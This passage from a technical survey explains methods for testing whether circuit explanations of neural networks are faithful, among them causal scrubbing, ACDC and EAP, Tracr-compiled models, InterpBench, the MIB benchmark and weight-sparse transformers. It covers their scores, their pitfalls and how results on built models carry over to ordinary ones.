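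The second refinement let the queries and keys depend on the current token and the two before it, and raised the score to 76%. An induction head may respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match, as in "X lamp river … X lamp". Tests on repeated random tokens would hardly reveal this difference, because almost every position in the second copy matches the first copy over several tokens.

The third refinement addressed information that average attention patterns still lost. At the word "Democratic", head 0.2 attends to every earlier "Democratic". Its average pattern doesn't show this, because the earlier copies are in different places in each text. The researchers let the previous-token head and the heads that behave like 0.2 run normally when forming the queries and keys, and the score rose to 91%.

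But this version doesn't specify what those heads do. A researcher could reach 100% the same way by declaring that everything in the model matters. For the fourth refinement, the researchers proposed that, in the queries, these heads can be treated as always attending to the current token. A first-layer head receives only token embeddings, so attending to another copy of "Democratic" gives it the same information as attending to the current one. They replaced the heads with versions that follow this rule, and took the difference between the real and simplified outputs from the other text. For the keys, they returned to the second refinement.

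The score fell from 91% to 86%, but the fourth refinement is arguably the better explanation because it gives a simple description of heads that the third left unexplained. The researchers later raised the score to 89% by adding exceptions for the previous-token head, which behaves differently after "a" or "an", around some quotation marks, and at full stops and the word "to". They admit that this addition is crude because it treats quite different exceptions as interchangeable.

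Most of these experiments tested which information reaches the induction heads and by what route. Unlike the example with three numbers, they didn't swap activations that supposedly represent the same feature, other than to test the rule about exceptions.

### The bracket-balancing study

Chan and colleagues tested features more directly in a transformer with three layers and two attention heads per layer. It was trained to decide whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced. For example, "(())" is balanced, but "())(" is not, even though it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The model classified 99.99% of randomly generated strings correctly.

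Earlier work had suggested that the model combines two checks. The count check tests whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. The depth check reads from right to left and tests whether the opening brackets ever outnumber the closing ones. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 supposedly pass on the result of the count check, and head 2.1 the result of the depth check. If so, the researchers could replace the output of head 2.0 on one string with its output on any other string that gives the same result on the count check.

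| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads check the count, one checks the depth | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The two heads also check that the first bracket is "(" | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Adds how the two heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Instead adds what the third head reads at each position | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Adds both | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Outputs shuffled among strings (baseline) | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

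The first two rows show how a slightly wrong feature can score well. Strings such as ")(" pass the count check, but head 2.0 treats them as unbalanced because they start with a closing bracket. Under the first hypothesis, the head's output on such a string could be swapped into the model's run on a balanced string. Correcting the feature halved the loss on balanced strings, from 1.31 to 0.65. The researchers note that nobody could have detected the error from the original 88%, because the two features usually agree.

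The scores in later rows are lower partly because the swaps became more demanding. To test what head 2.1 reads, the researchers took its input at each position from a different string. One sign of imbalance at any position can be enough for this head to reject the string, so small errors accumulate. If each of 40 swaps had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, at least one would occur in 55% of balanced strings. The test of the final hypothesis combined up to 51 different inputs in a single run.

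The researchers later pointed out that the fully scrubbed model did worse than a constant guess. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, so a predictor that always gave "balanced" a probability of 0.26 would have a loss of

$$-(0.26\ln 0.26 + 0.74\ln 0.74) \approx 0.573$$

The scrubbed model's loss was 1.22. On the study's own scale, the constant guess would recover about 87% of the loss, more than the 72% recovered by the final hypothesis. This is possible because the baseline comes from shuffling the outputs, which makes its predictions very confident and often wrong. Log loss penalizes such predictions heavily.

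The researchers defended the result by arguing that the scrubbed model is also overconfident, and that rescaling its outputs would probably make it much better than a constant guess. The accuracy figures partly support this, since the scrubbed model was right 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time. The explanation therefore accounts for some of the model's behaviour, but a reader who saw only "72% of the loss recovered" would probably overestimate how much.

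### What the numbers mean

Shlegeris later regretted assuming that the scores were easy to interpret. A score near 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically right, but a lower score could mean either that it misses only minor factors or that it is too incomplete to be useful. Shlegeris proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs on which the model fails.

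*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a later study, illustrates this kind of check using models trained with most of their weights at zero. One of these models predicts whether a Python list closes with one bracket or two. The researchers found that it averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, so the signal should get weaker as a list gets longer. They therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, which they could not have predicted from knowing only which components matter. The model did fail on them, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

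Even these circuits did not meet the standard of causal scrubbing. A node that represents a yes-or-no feature should need only two values, so one test restricted every node in a circuit to two. The circuits still worked for some tasks but not for others. It was also much harder for the circuits to keep working when the researchers replaced the supposedly irrelevant nodes with randomly drawn values rather than their means, so they settled for means.

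In a later review of the work, Shlegeris still considered the metric the most reasonable one available, but doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy examples. Redwood Research stopped working on interpretability partly because of the poor scores. Others have continued to use the approach. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues listed causal scrubbing as one of two popular ways to check a circuit causally. The other, *interchange interventions*, also replaces activations with those from another input, but tests whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged.

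### Errors that cancel

A high score can also be misleading. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) tried the method on small hand-written programs whose correct explanations they knew. In their first experiment, the program added four digits from left to right. They tested 24 hypotheses about the order of addition, and the scrubbed loss was generally higher for hypotheses with more wrong steps.

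They then constructed a false hypothesis that passes. A program adds up a list of numbers whose last element is 1 or −1, but its result is always 2 too high, so its average error is 2. According to the hypothesis, the program ignores the last element, so causal scrubbing replaces that element at random.

| Real last element | Replacement | Share of cases | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
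| 1 | 1 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 25% | 2 | 4 |

The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss even though the program uses the last element. The swap corrects the program's mistake in a quarter of cases and makes it worse by the same amount in another quarter. Scheurer and colleagues expect such cancellation mainly when a model does a task poorly, because a swap can't improve answers that are already good.

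They recommend looking at the loss on individual examples. In the table, the error changes by 2 in half the cases, so the average absolute change is 1, which shows that the hypothesis is false. Redwood researchers told them that Redwood had also begun to look at individual losses.

A commenter on the same post suggested comparing the scrubbed and original outputs directly, for example by KL divergence. The objection, which also applies to KL divergence in other circuit tests, is that this counts variation no explanation needs to reproduce. Chan and colleagues add that comparing full outputs would require an explanation even of an untrained model with random weights.

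Shlegeris proposed an adversarial version in reply to Scheurer and colleagues. An opponent chooses whichever set of allowed swaps makes the hypothesis look worst, instead of making as many random swaps as the hypothesis allows. In the example, the opponent could always replace −1 with 1 and change nothing else, which would raise the average error from 2 to 3. Scheurer and colleagues agreed that this would catch the errors in their main examples, but pointed out that a worst-case score is less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is.

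### Different algorithms with the same results

In another example, Scheurer and colleagues used a program that receives two digits from 1 to 9 and checks whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$. They tested the hypothesis that the program checks whether $x_0 > x_1$. The two conditions are equivalent for positive numbers, so every allowed swap preserves the answer and the hypothesis gets a perfect score. But the program computes two reciprocals that aren't part of the hypothesis. The conditions would give different answers on some other inputs, such as $x_0 = 2$ and $x_1 = -1$, where the first is false and the second is true.

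Strictly speaking, the hypothesis isn't wrong, because it only describes what the program as a whole computes. Shlegeris replied that causal scrubbing can distinguish two sorting algorithms if the hypothesis names their intermediate steps and matches each step to a part of the model. A single node labelled "sorts the list" is compatible with any sorting algorithm. Scheurer and colleagues agree, but they found the mistake easy to make in practice when one algorithm seems obvious.

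The data can also limit how specific a test is. If no other input in the dataset shares the feature that a node supposedly represents, there is nothing to swap in. Artificial inputs help because a researcher can generate as many with that feature as the test needs.

### Checking the intermediate steps

Causal scrubbing evaluates an explanation by the model's final output. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) also compares the intermediate results. It treats the explanation as a program that runs alongside the model and is divided into the same number of steps. A function $\alpha_i$ translates the model's activations after step $i$ into the program's terms, such as a list of clauses, and a function $\gamma_i$ translates those terms back into activations.

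Let $T_i(x)$ be the model's state after its first $i$ steps on input $x$, $H_i$ the program's first $i$ steps, $h_i$ its step $i$ alone, and $R_i$ the rest of the model after step $i$. Palumbo and colleagues' four axioms require each of these equations to hold on all but a small share $\varepsilon$ of inputs:

1. $\alpha_i(T_i(x)) = H_i(\alpha_0(x))$. The program, run from the beginning, reaches the same intermediate result as the model.
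2. $\alpha_i(T_i(x)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(T_{i-1}(x)))$. A single step of the program gives the model's next result when it starts from the model's previous one.
3. $R_i(\gamma_i(H_i(\alpha_0(x)))) = T(x)$, where $T(x)$ is the model's final output. Replacing all the model's steps up to $i$ with the program leaves the output the same.
4. $R_i(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(T_{i-1}(x))))) = T(x)$. Replacing only step $i$ leaves the output the same.

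The first and third axioms are there because errors accumulate. If each of ten steps fails on a different 5% of inputs, every step looks accurate on its own, but the whole program could fail on half of all inputs.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer they had trained on 2-SAT, a logic problem. Each input is a formula of ten clauses, such as "$x_0$ or not $x_1$", over up to five true-or-false variables. The task is to determine whether any assignment of values makes every clause true, and the model was right 99.76% of the time. On their account, the first layer parses the formula into a list of clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons respond to formulas that particular assignments satisfy, and the model outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

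Two descriptions of the neurons were compared. In the simple one, a neuron is active if at least one assignment on a list satisfies the formula. The other uses decision trees, which can also represent assignments that make a neuron less active. The table gives upper 95% confidence limits for the error rates.

| Step | Wrong intermediate result | Output changes after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the clauses | 0.004% | 4.2% |
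| Neurons, simple lists | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Neurons, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |

The simple lists describe the neurons less accurately, but replacing the neurons with the lists changes the output less often. The output depends mainly on whether any neuron is active, so many errors about individual neurons don't affect it. A researcher who looked only at outputs would have preferred the less accurate description.

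The results also depend on how the researcher designs the translation functions. When the program marked a neuron as active, Palumbo and colleagues set its activation to 2, although the threshold for counting as active was 0.5. Without this amplification, replacing the neurons changed the output on 13.5% of formulas with the simple lists and 24.9% with the decision trees.

Their other case was a published explanation of a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, which means that it gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. According to this explanation, the model represents the inputs $a$ and $b$ as sines and cosines at five frequencies $w_k$ and uses trigonometric identities to combine them. It then scores each possible answer $c$ by

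$$\sum_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer, so that answer gets the highest score. The original study already included evidence similar to that needed for the second and fourth axioms, but none for the first and third. Palumbo and colleagues found no violations of the four axioms in their test set, giving an upper limit of 0.0335% on the error rate.

That success depends on what counts as the same intermediate result. The sines and cosines are continuous, so the program's values never match the model's exactly. For the second step, Palumbo and colleagues counted two results as equal if they had the same effect on everything that followed. When they rounded the values to one decimal place instead, the first two axioms failed on every input. The looser definition ignores differences that don't affect the answer, but it weakens the check on the model's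 internal steps that those axioms were added to provide.

### The same output by another mechanism

When researchers can't interpret a model's components, they sometimes replace them with something easier to interpret. A *transcoder*, for example, replaces an MLP layer. It learns to predict the layer's output from its input, with a penalty that keeps only a few of its features active at a time. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, constructed a case where a transcoder produces the right outputs but computes them differently from the original layer.

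The layer in this example takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It handles each number separately:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. On random data, the transcoder learned almost exactly these features. Olah then made one particular input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear in 5% of the training examples. The transcoder now learned an additional feature that responds to $p$ as a whole and outputs $p$. The layer itself has no such feature and treats $p$ like any other input.

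The penalty causes this. If the transcoder used the layer's own mechanism, $p$ would activate three features, one for each 1. The memorised feature produces the same output alone, so it incurs a smaller penalty. The more often $p$ appears and the stronger the penalty, the more memorising $p$ reduces the transcoder's loss.

Changing the input slightly would reveal the difference, even though the outputs on $p$ match. Suppose the memorised feature outputs $p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, which gives $(1, 1, 1, 0, \ldots)$ when the input is $p$. If the first entry of the input rises to 1.1, the real layer returns $(1.1, 1, 1, 0, \ldots)$, but the memorised feature returns $(1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 0, \ldots)$.

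To correct the transcoder, Olah added a penalty for differences between its *Jacobian* and the layer's. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The penalty removed the memorised feature, but some of the remaining features were still slightly off. Olah calls the work preliminary and doesn't expect an exact match to be the right goal in real models. When a model stores several features in the same neurons, its Jacobian also contains side effects that a good explanation should leave out.

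*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related problem with transcoders that span several layers. In a toy model that computes logical functions in several steps, such transcoders could replace the sequence with a sum of one-step shortcuts. They reproduced the model's behaviour but omitted its intermediate steps, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. The researchers also found preliminary signs of the problem in real language models, where two kinds of transcoder sometimes implied very different circuits for the same behaviour.

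*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the general objection that matching outputs tests behaviour, so it can't distinguish mechanisms that behave alike. Testing on unfamiliar inputs helps only if the mechanisms behave differently on them. Georg Lange, who worked on the cross-layer study, points out that one model could multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school, and both could be right for every pair of numbers.

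## Trying the tests on models whose circuit is known

Because Scheurer and colleagues had written the program themselves, they could show that a false explanation passes causal scrubbing. Nobody wrote GPT-2 small's algorithm, so when a circuit in that model passes a test, researchers have no known answer to check the result against. They have tried to solve this problem by using circuits that other people found by hand, and by building models whose circuit they know from the start.

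### Published circuits as an answer key

Conmy and colleagues needed an answer key to evaluate ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), their edge-by-edge search. ACDC works backwards through the model:

1. Start with the complete graph and choose a threshold $\tau$.
2. Go to the output. Take one edge that runs into it, give that edge its value from the corrupted prompt, and run the model.
3. If this raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than $\tau$, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
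4. After trying every edge into a component, move to the next component back and repeat, until only the input remains.

If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the current subgraph and $H'$ the same subgraph without the edge, ACDC drops the edge when

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H') - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total, so many small losses can add up.

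To score a search, Conmy and colleagues compared its edges with those of a published circuit:

$$\text{true positive rate} = \frac{\text{published edges found}}{\text{all published edges}}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{other edges found}}{\text{all other edges}}$$

Using the task's own metric instead of KL divergence, ACDC kept 68 edges on the greater-than task. All 68 were in the circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found by hand, so the false positive rate was zero. The edges covered all five of the circuit's component types. But the circuit has 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' version, so the true positive rate was $68/262 \approx 26\%$.

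Lowering the threshold keeps more edges and tends to raise both rates. Plotting one rate against the other for many thresholds gives a curve, and the area under it is the search's score. The area is 1 if the search finds every published edge before it adds a wrong one, and about 0.5 if it picks edges at random. A search can score well and still return a poor circuit, because wrong edges vastly outnumber right ones. On the greater-than task, a false positive rate of 1% means about 320 wrong edges, more than the published circuit contains.

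The greater problem is that the answer key may be wrong. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the human-found circuits they use as keys probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. Their docstring key has 37 edges, which the task's designers had proposed but could not test because they had no software for editing single edges. When Conmy and colleagues ran this circuit, its average logit difference was −1.6, compared with 0.48 for the full model, so it usually gives a wrong argument a higher logit than the correct one. A search that matched the key perfectly would return a circuit with the same failure.

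The indirect object circuit is also unreliable as a ground truth. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) measured how often GPT-2 small gives a wrong answer when one component's output is replaced with its output on another sentence. The average was 2.8% for components in the published circuit and 0.9% for those outside it, but some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. These averages exclude the first MLP layer, where the rate was 99.9%, because Wang and colleagues had not studied it.

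Researchers still use recovery of published circuits as evidence. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a single policy that removes edges from GPT-2 small, then applied it to tasks it had not trained on. The policy's circuit for gendered pronouns contained all seven heads named in earlier work, and its circuit for subject-verb agreement contained 11 of 12. These figures measure only how many of the named heads a circuit includes, so a circuit that included every head in the model would score perfectly. The policy's circuits on the new tasks had between 480 and 1,175 edges. Khadka therefore also checked that removing each circuit destroyed the behaviour and that random subgraphs of the same size could not produce it.

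### Overlap is not faithfulness

Even when the true circuit is known, only counting matching edges can mislead researchers. Suppose the true circuit is a chain of ten edges from input to output. A search that finds nine of them has 90% overlap, but the missing edge breaks the chain, so the circuit it found can't do the task at all. If the true circuit instead has nine essential edges and one that barely matters, a search that misses only the unimportant edge also has 90% overlap, but its circuit works almost perfectly.

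Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, found this problem when they compared two fast search methods. ACDC has to run the model at least once for every edge. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) instead estimates the effect of corrupting all the edges from two forward runs and one backward run, which computes gradients. For an edge from $u$ to $v$, its score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L$$

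where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v L$ is how steeply the loss changes with the input to $v$ on the clean prompt. Here the loss is the task metric with its sign reversed.

EAP's estimate fails where the loss is flat. Suppose the loss is $\max(0, 1-z)$, where $z$ is an activation that equals 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting the edge raises the loss from 0 to 1, but the gradient at $z = 2$ is zero, so EAP scores the edge zero.

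Hanna and colleagues' alternative, *EAP with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts, usually five. If the blends give $z$ the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the gradients are −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0. Multiplying their average, −0.4, by the change in activation gives $(0-2)\times(-0.4) = 0.8$, close to the true effect of 1.

"Have Faith in Faithfulness" tested EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small, including subject-verb agreement and matching capitals to countries. Both methods' circuits shared most of their components with reference circuits found by patching. Yet EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all the tasks and more faithful on many, a difference that measuring overlap alone would have missed.

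### Tracr: compiling a program into weights

The surest way to know a model's circuit is to write it. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, presented a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer. It produced the X-Proportion model, over which Miller and colleagues later disputed which edges belong to the true circuit. Programs for Tracr use RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what attention and MLP layers can do. This one, adapted from an example by Lindner and colleagues, sorts a list of numbers without repeats:

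```
is_smaller  = select(tokens, tokens, <)
new_place   = selector_width(is_smaller)
source      = select(new_place, indices, ==)
sorted_list = aggregate(source, tokens)
```

`select` compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that satisfy the condition. `selector_width` counts the marks for each position, and `aggregate` averages the values at the marked positions. Lindner and colleagues print the first comparison as `<=`, which also counts the number itself, but `<` gives the right result when places are numbered from 0.

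| Line | Result for the list 3, 1, 2 | Part of the compiled model |
|---|---|---|
| `is_smaller` | 3 has two smaller numbers, 1 has none, 2 has one | First attention layer |
| `new_place` | 2, 0, 1 | First attention and MLP layers |
| `source` | Place 0 reads the second number, place 1 the third, place 2 the first | Second attention layer: where it attends |
| `sorted_list` | 1, 2, 3 | Second attention layer: what it copies |

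The second MLP layer does nothing. Tracr includes it because each attention layer in this architecture comes with an MLP layer.

To compile a program, Tracr works out which values each variable can take, turns each operation into an attention or MLP block, and arranges the blocks in layers. It then gives each variable separate dimensions in the residual stream. In the X-Proportion model, which has 14 dimensions, twelve hold the input, one marks each "x", and one holds the running share of "x" tokens.

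Compiled models have tidier weights than trained ones. Most of their weights are exactly zero, and they have no layer normalisation. Trained models also seem to use *superposition*, which means they store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. A search method that works when each variable has its own dimensions may fail when variables share them.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The X-Proportion model worked about as well with six dimensions as with 14. The compressed sorting model was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs no longer closely matched the original's, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be a perfect match). It seemed to store each target position as a single number, whereas the compiled model used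 a separate dimension for each possible position. Training only the compression matrix had still changed the mechanism, so the program no longer described exactly how the model worked.

### InterpBench: training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers, to have models with ordinary-looking weights and known circuits. They trained 85 to follow Tracr programs and one to follow a simplified version of the indirect object circuit.

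They started from *interchange intervention training*, an existing method that assigns each step of a program to a component of the network. During training, the method runs both on one input, replaces a step's result and the matching component's activation with those from a second input, and penalises any difference between the outputs. For example, X-Proportion should output 0, 1/2 and 1/3 for the string y, x, z. For the string x, x, w, its marking step gives 1, 1, 0. If those marks replace the ones for the first string, the program outputs 1, 1 and 2/3. The network is trained to give the same outputs when the component assigned to marking takes its activation from the second string.

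Let $P$ be the program, $T$ the transformer, $b$ the input they run on and $s$ the input that supplies the swapped value. If $\Pi(V)$ is the component assigned to step $V$, the training loss is

$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(P_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\; T_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

This leaves a loophole, because training never swaps the activations of components that have no assigned step. They can do part of the work, and the supposed circuit is then incomplete. Gupta and colleagues' *strict* version adds a second loss for these components:

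$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\; T_{U \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

where $U$ is an unassigned component and $y_b$ is the right answer for $b$. Swapping $U$ should leave the answer unchanged. A third loss rewards correct answers when nothing is swapped.

Gupta and colleagues compared models trained with and without the strict loss on 16 programs. Many components outside the circuit still affected the output without the strict loss, but they had almost no effect when it was used. The strict models' weights also looked much more like those of an ordinarily trained network than the Tracr models' weights did. For one MLP matrix in X-Proportion, the KL divergence between the weight distribution and that of an ordinary network was 0.16 for the strict model and 6.87 for the Tracr model.

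### A true circuit can fail the test

InterpBench can also show whether a faithfulness test gives a correct circuit a high score. Gupta and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside the known circuit in each of the 16 models, which should have made no difference. Of the 14 models that choose between categories, two kept an accuracy of 100% and the other 12 scored between 63% and 97%. The two models that output numbers scored 53% and 0%.

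The model that scored 0% was X-Proportion, and its score depends heavily on how close an answer must be to count as correct. Gupta and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it was off by 0.05 or more. With a tolerance of 0.25, accuracy was 84%, although that is a wide margin for a number between 0 and 1.

These failures have two plausible causes. Training had swapped only one unassigned component at a time, so the model had never encountered the state produced by ablating all of them together. The known circuits may also not be entirely correct. Several components outside them had large effects under zero ablation. Gupta and colleagues suggest this could mean either that the circuits are imperfect or that zero ablation is unreliable. For 69 later models, they changed the training to swap a random half of the unassigned components at once, to discourage backups like those in GPT-2 small.

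A low faithfulness score is weak evidence against a circuit unless the researcher knows how a correct circuit would score under the same ablation.

### How search methods did on InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues ran five search methods on the 16 models and compared the areas under their curves. ACDC did significantly better than EAP and than both versions of *subnetwork probing*, which uses gradient descent to learn which nodes or edges to keep. The difference between ACDC and EAP-IG was not statistically significant.

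These results are clearer than those from published circuits, where ACDC and subnetwork probing had seemed about equally good. On InterpBench, a randomly chosen ACDC score beat a randomly chosen score from node-based subnetwork probing about 74% of the time ($p \approx 0.0004$).

EAP's poor result may be due more to the models than to the method. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models until they passed every swap test perfectly. EAP relies on gradients at a single point, so it gets little information from such a model. ACDC doesn't use gradients, and EAP-IG computes them at several points.

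### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark that covers ordinary language models and one model with a known circuit. Its circuit track has four tasks: indirect object identification, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. The ordinary models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The fifth model, trained by InterpBench's method, has a known circuit for indirect object identification. Researchers can submit their circuits for evaluation on a private test set, which for the indirect object task uses names that don't appear in the public data.

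The benchmark scores a search method across many circuit sizes instead of judging one circuit. Let $f(C_k)$ be the normalised faithfulness of the circuit that the method finds when it may keep a share $k$ of the edges. The two scores are the *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) and the *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD):

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

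Mueller and colleagues approximate these areas from circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. A higher CPR means the method finds components that help the model do the task. A CMD near zero means its circuits behave like the full model, including any parts that work against the right answer. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 1.5 at nearly every size would have a CPR of about 1.5 and a CMD of about 0.5. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 0.9 would have a CPR of about 0.9 and a CMD of about 0.1, so it would score worse than the first method on CPR but better on CMD.

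Both areas weight large circuits heavily. Half of each integral covers circuits with more than half of the model's edges, and only a hundredth covers circuits with less than 1% of the edges, such as the 68-edge circuit for greater-than. A method could therefore score well without finding good small circuits.

The table gives some of the results. The column for the known circuit gives the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate. The other columns give CMD.

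| Search method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Indirect object, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching each edge separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not run |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
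| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average across the benchmark, with plain EAP and a few other methods close behind. Searches that chose whole nodes did poorly because including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges. Searches that used corrupted activations usually beat those that used mean activations, but the benchmark also uses corrupted activations to test circuits, which gives those searches an advantage.

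EAP and EAP-IG only estimate the effect of patching each edge, but measuring it exactly doesn't always work better. The exact measurement did best on GPT-2 small but much worse on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. Measuring edges one at a time can also fail to predict what happens when many are removed at once.

### Do results on built models carry over?

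Lindner and colleagues call compiled models a minimum bar, and Gupta and colleagues argue similarly that methods that fail on InterpBench will not find faithful circuits in large language models. This seems reasonable, since a model with one task and a known circuit ought to be easier to analyse than GPT-2.

The benchmark's results cast doubt on even this modest claim. Patching each edge separately scored 0.28 on the known circuit, worse than guessing, but had the best CMD for the same task in GPT-2 small. Information flow routes, a method that looks for similar vectors instead of intervening, recovered the known circuit as well as EAP-IG with blended inputs did, but did much worse than it on the ordinary models. EAP did badly on InterpBench's 16 models but well on most of Mueller and colleagues' tasks. The comparison is imperfect because recovery and CMD measure different things, and the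 benchmark includes only one model with a known circuit. Still, a researcher who chose a method by its score on that model could have ended up with a poor one for GPT-2.

Built models also differ from ordinary ones in ways that affect the search for a circuit. In InterpBench's indirect object model, swapping the typical circuit component changed the answer 99% of the time, compared with an average of 2.8% for components in the published GPT-2 small circuit. Components with such large effects are much easier to find. Each InterpBench model also performs only one task, so its components don't have to serve several tasks, and its training discourages the overlapping roles and backups that complicate GPT-2.

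Specific failures found in built models carry over to ordinary models better than rankings do. Experiments on built models have shown that a true circuit can fail a mean-ablation test, and that a component can look unnecessary because the corrupted prompt preserves the information that component carries. Neither problem depends on unusual weights, so researchers should expect both in ordinary models, though they can't use built models to estimate how often.

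### Sparse models that people can read

OpenAI researchers instead let a model learn its own circuits but made them small enough for a person to check. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes an ordinary network as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". The researchers therefore trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

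*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* tests these models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. To find a circuit, the researchers trained a mask that removes as many nodes as possible while keeping the task loss at 0.15, which means the model typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%. Each node is a single neuron or channel that reads from or writes to part of the model, a much finer unit than an attention head. At equal loss on the training text, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than an ordinary model's.

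One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal, which makes the matching mark more likely.

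The researchers could follow every connection. Replacing all other nodes with their averages preserved the behaviour, and removing the circuit severely damaged that behaviour. The main components have only 41 edges to the rest of the model, so a person might be able to understand them without knowing the task in advance.

Other circuits were harder to interpret. The main components of the circuit that counts nested brackets have 283 edges, and some omitted parts add another 1,217. But the researchers understood the circuit well enough to make it fail. It averages its open-bracket signal over all the earlier text, so when they put an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a simple list, the model closed the list with two brackets instead of one.

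These circuits weren't known in advance. Researchers had to find them by pruning, remove some leftover nodes by hand and interpret the rest, which took about a day per circuit. Some nodes also have additional meanings on the full training text. But other people can inspect the whole explanation, down to individual weights.

This legibility depends on sparsity. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* states that they are still difficult to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

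Some direct evidence, besides the long nested lists that confused both kinds of model, suggests that sparse models' circuits resemble those of ordinary models. The researchers trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with *bridges* that translate activations between the two at each layer. They gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark, and translated that change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon also had the expected effect, but it was weaker. The researchers chose both signals by hand and trained the sparse model to match the ordinary one, so these results don't show that an independently trained sparse model would use the same circuits.

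## Comparing with random circuits, and whether the circuit is unique

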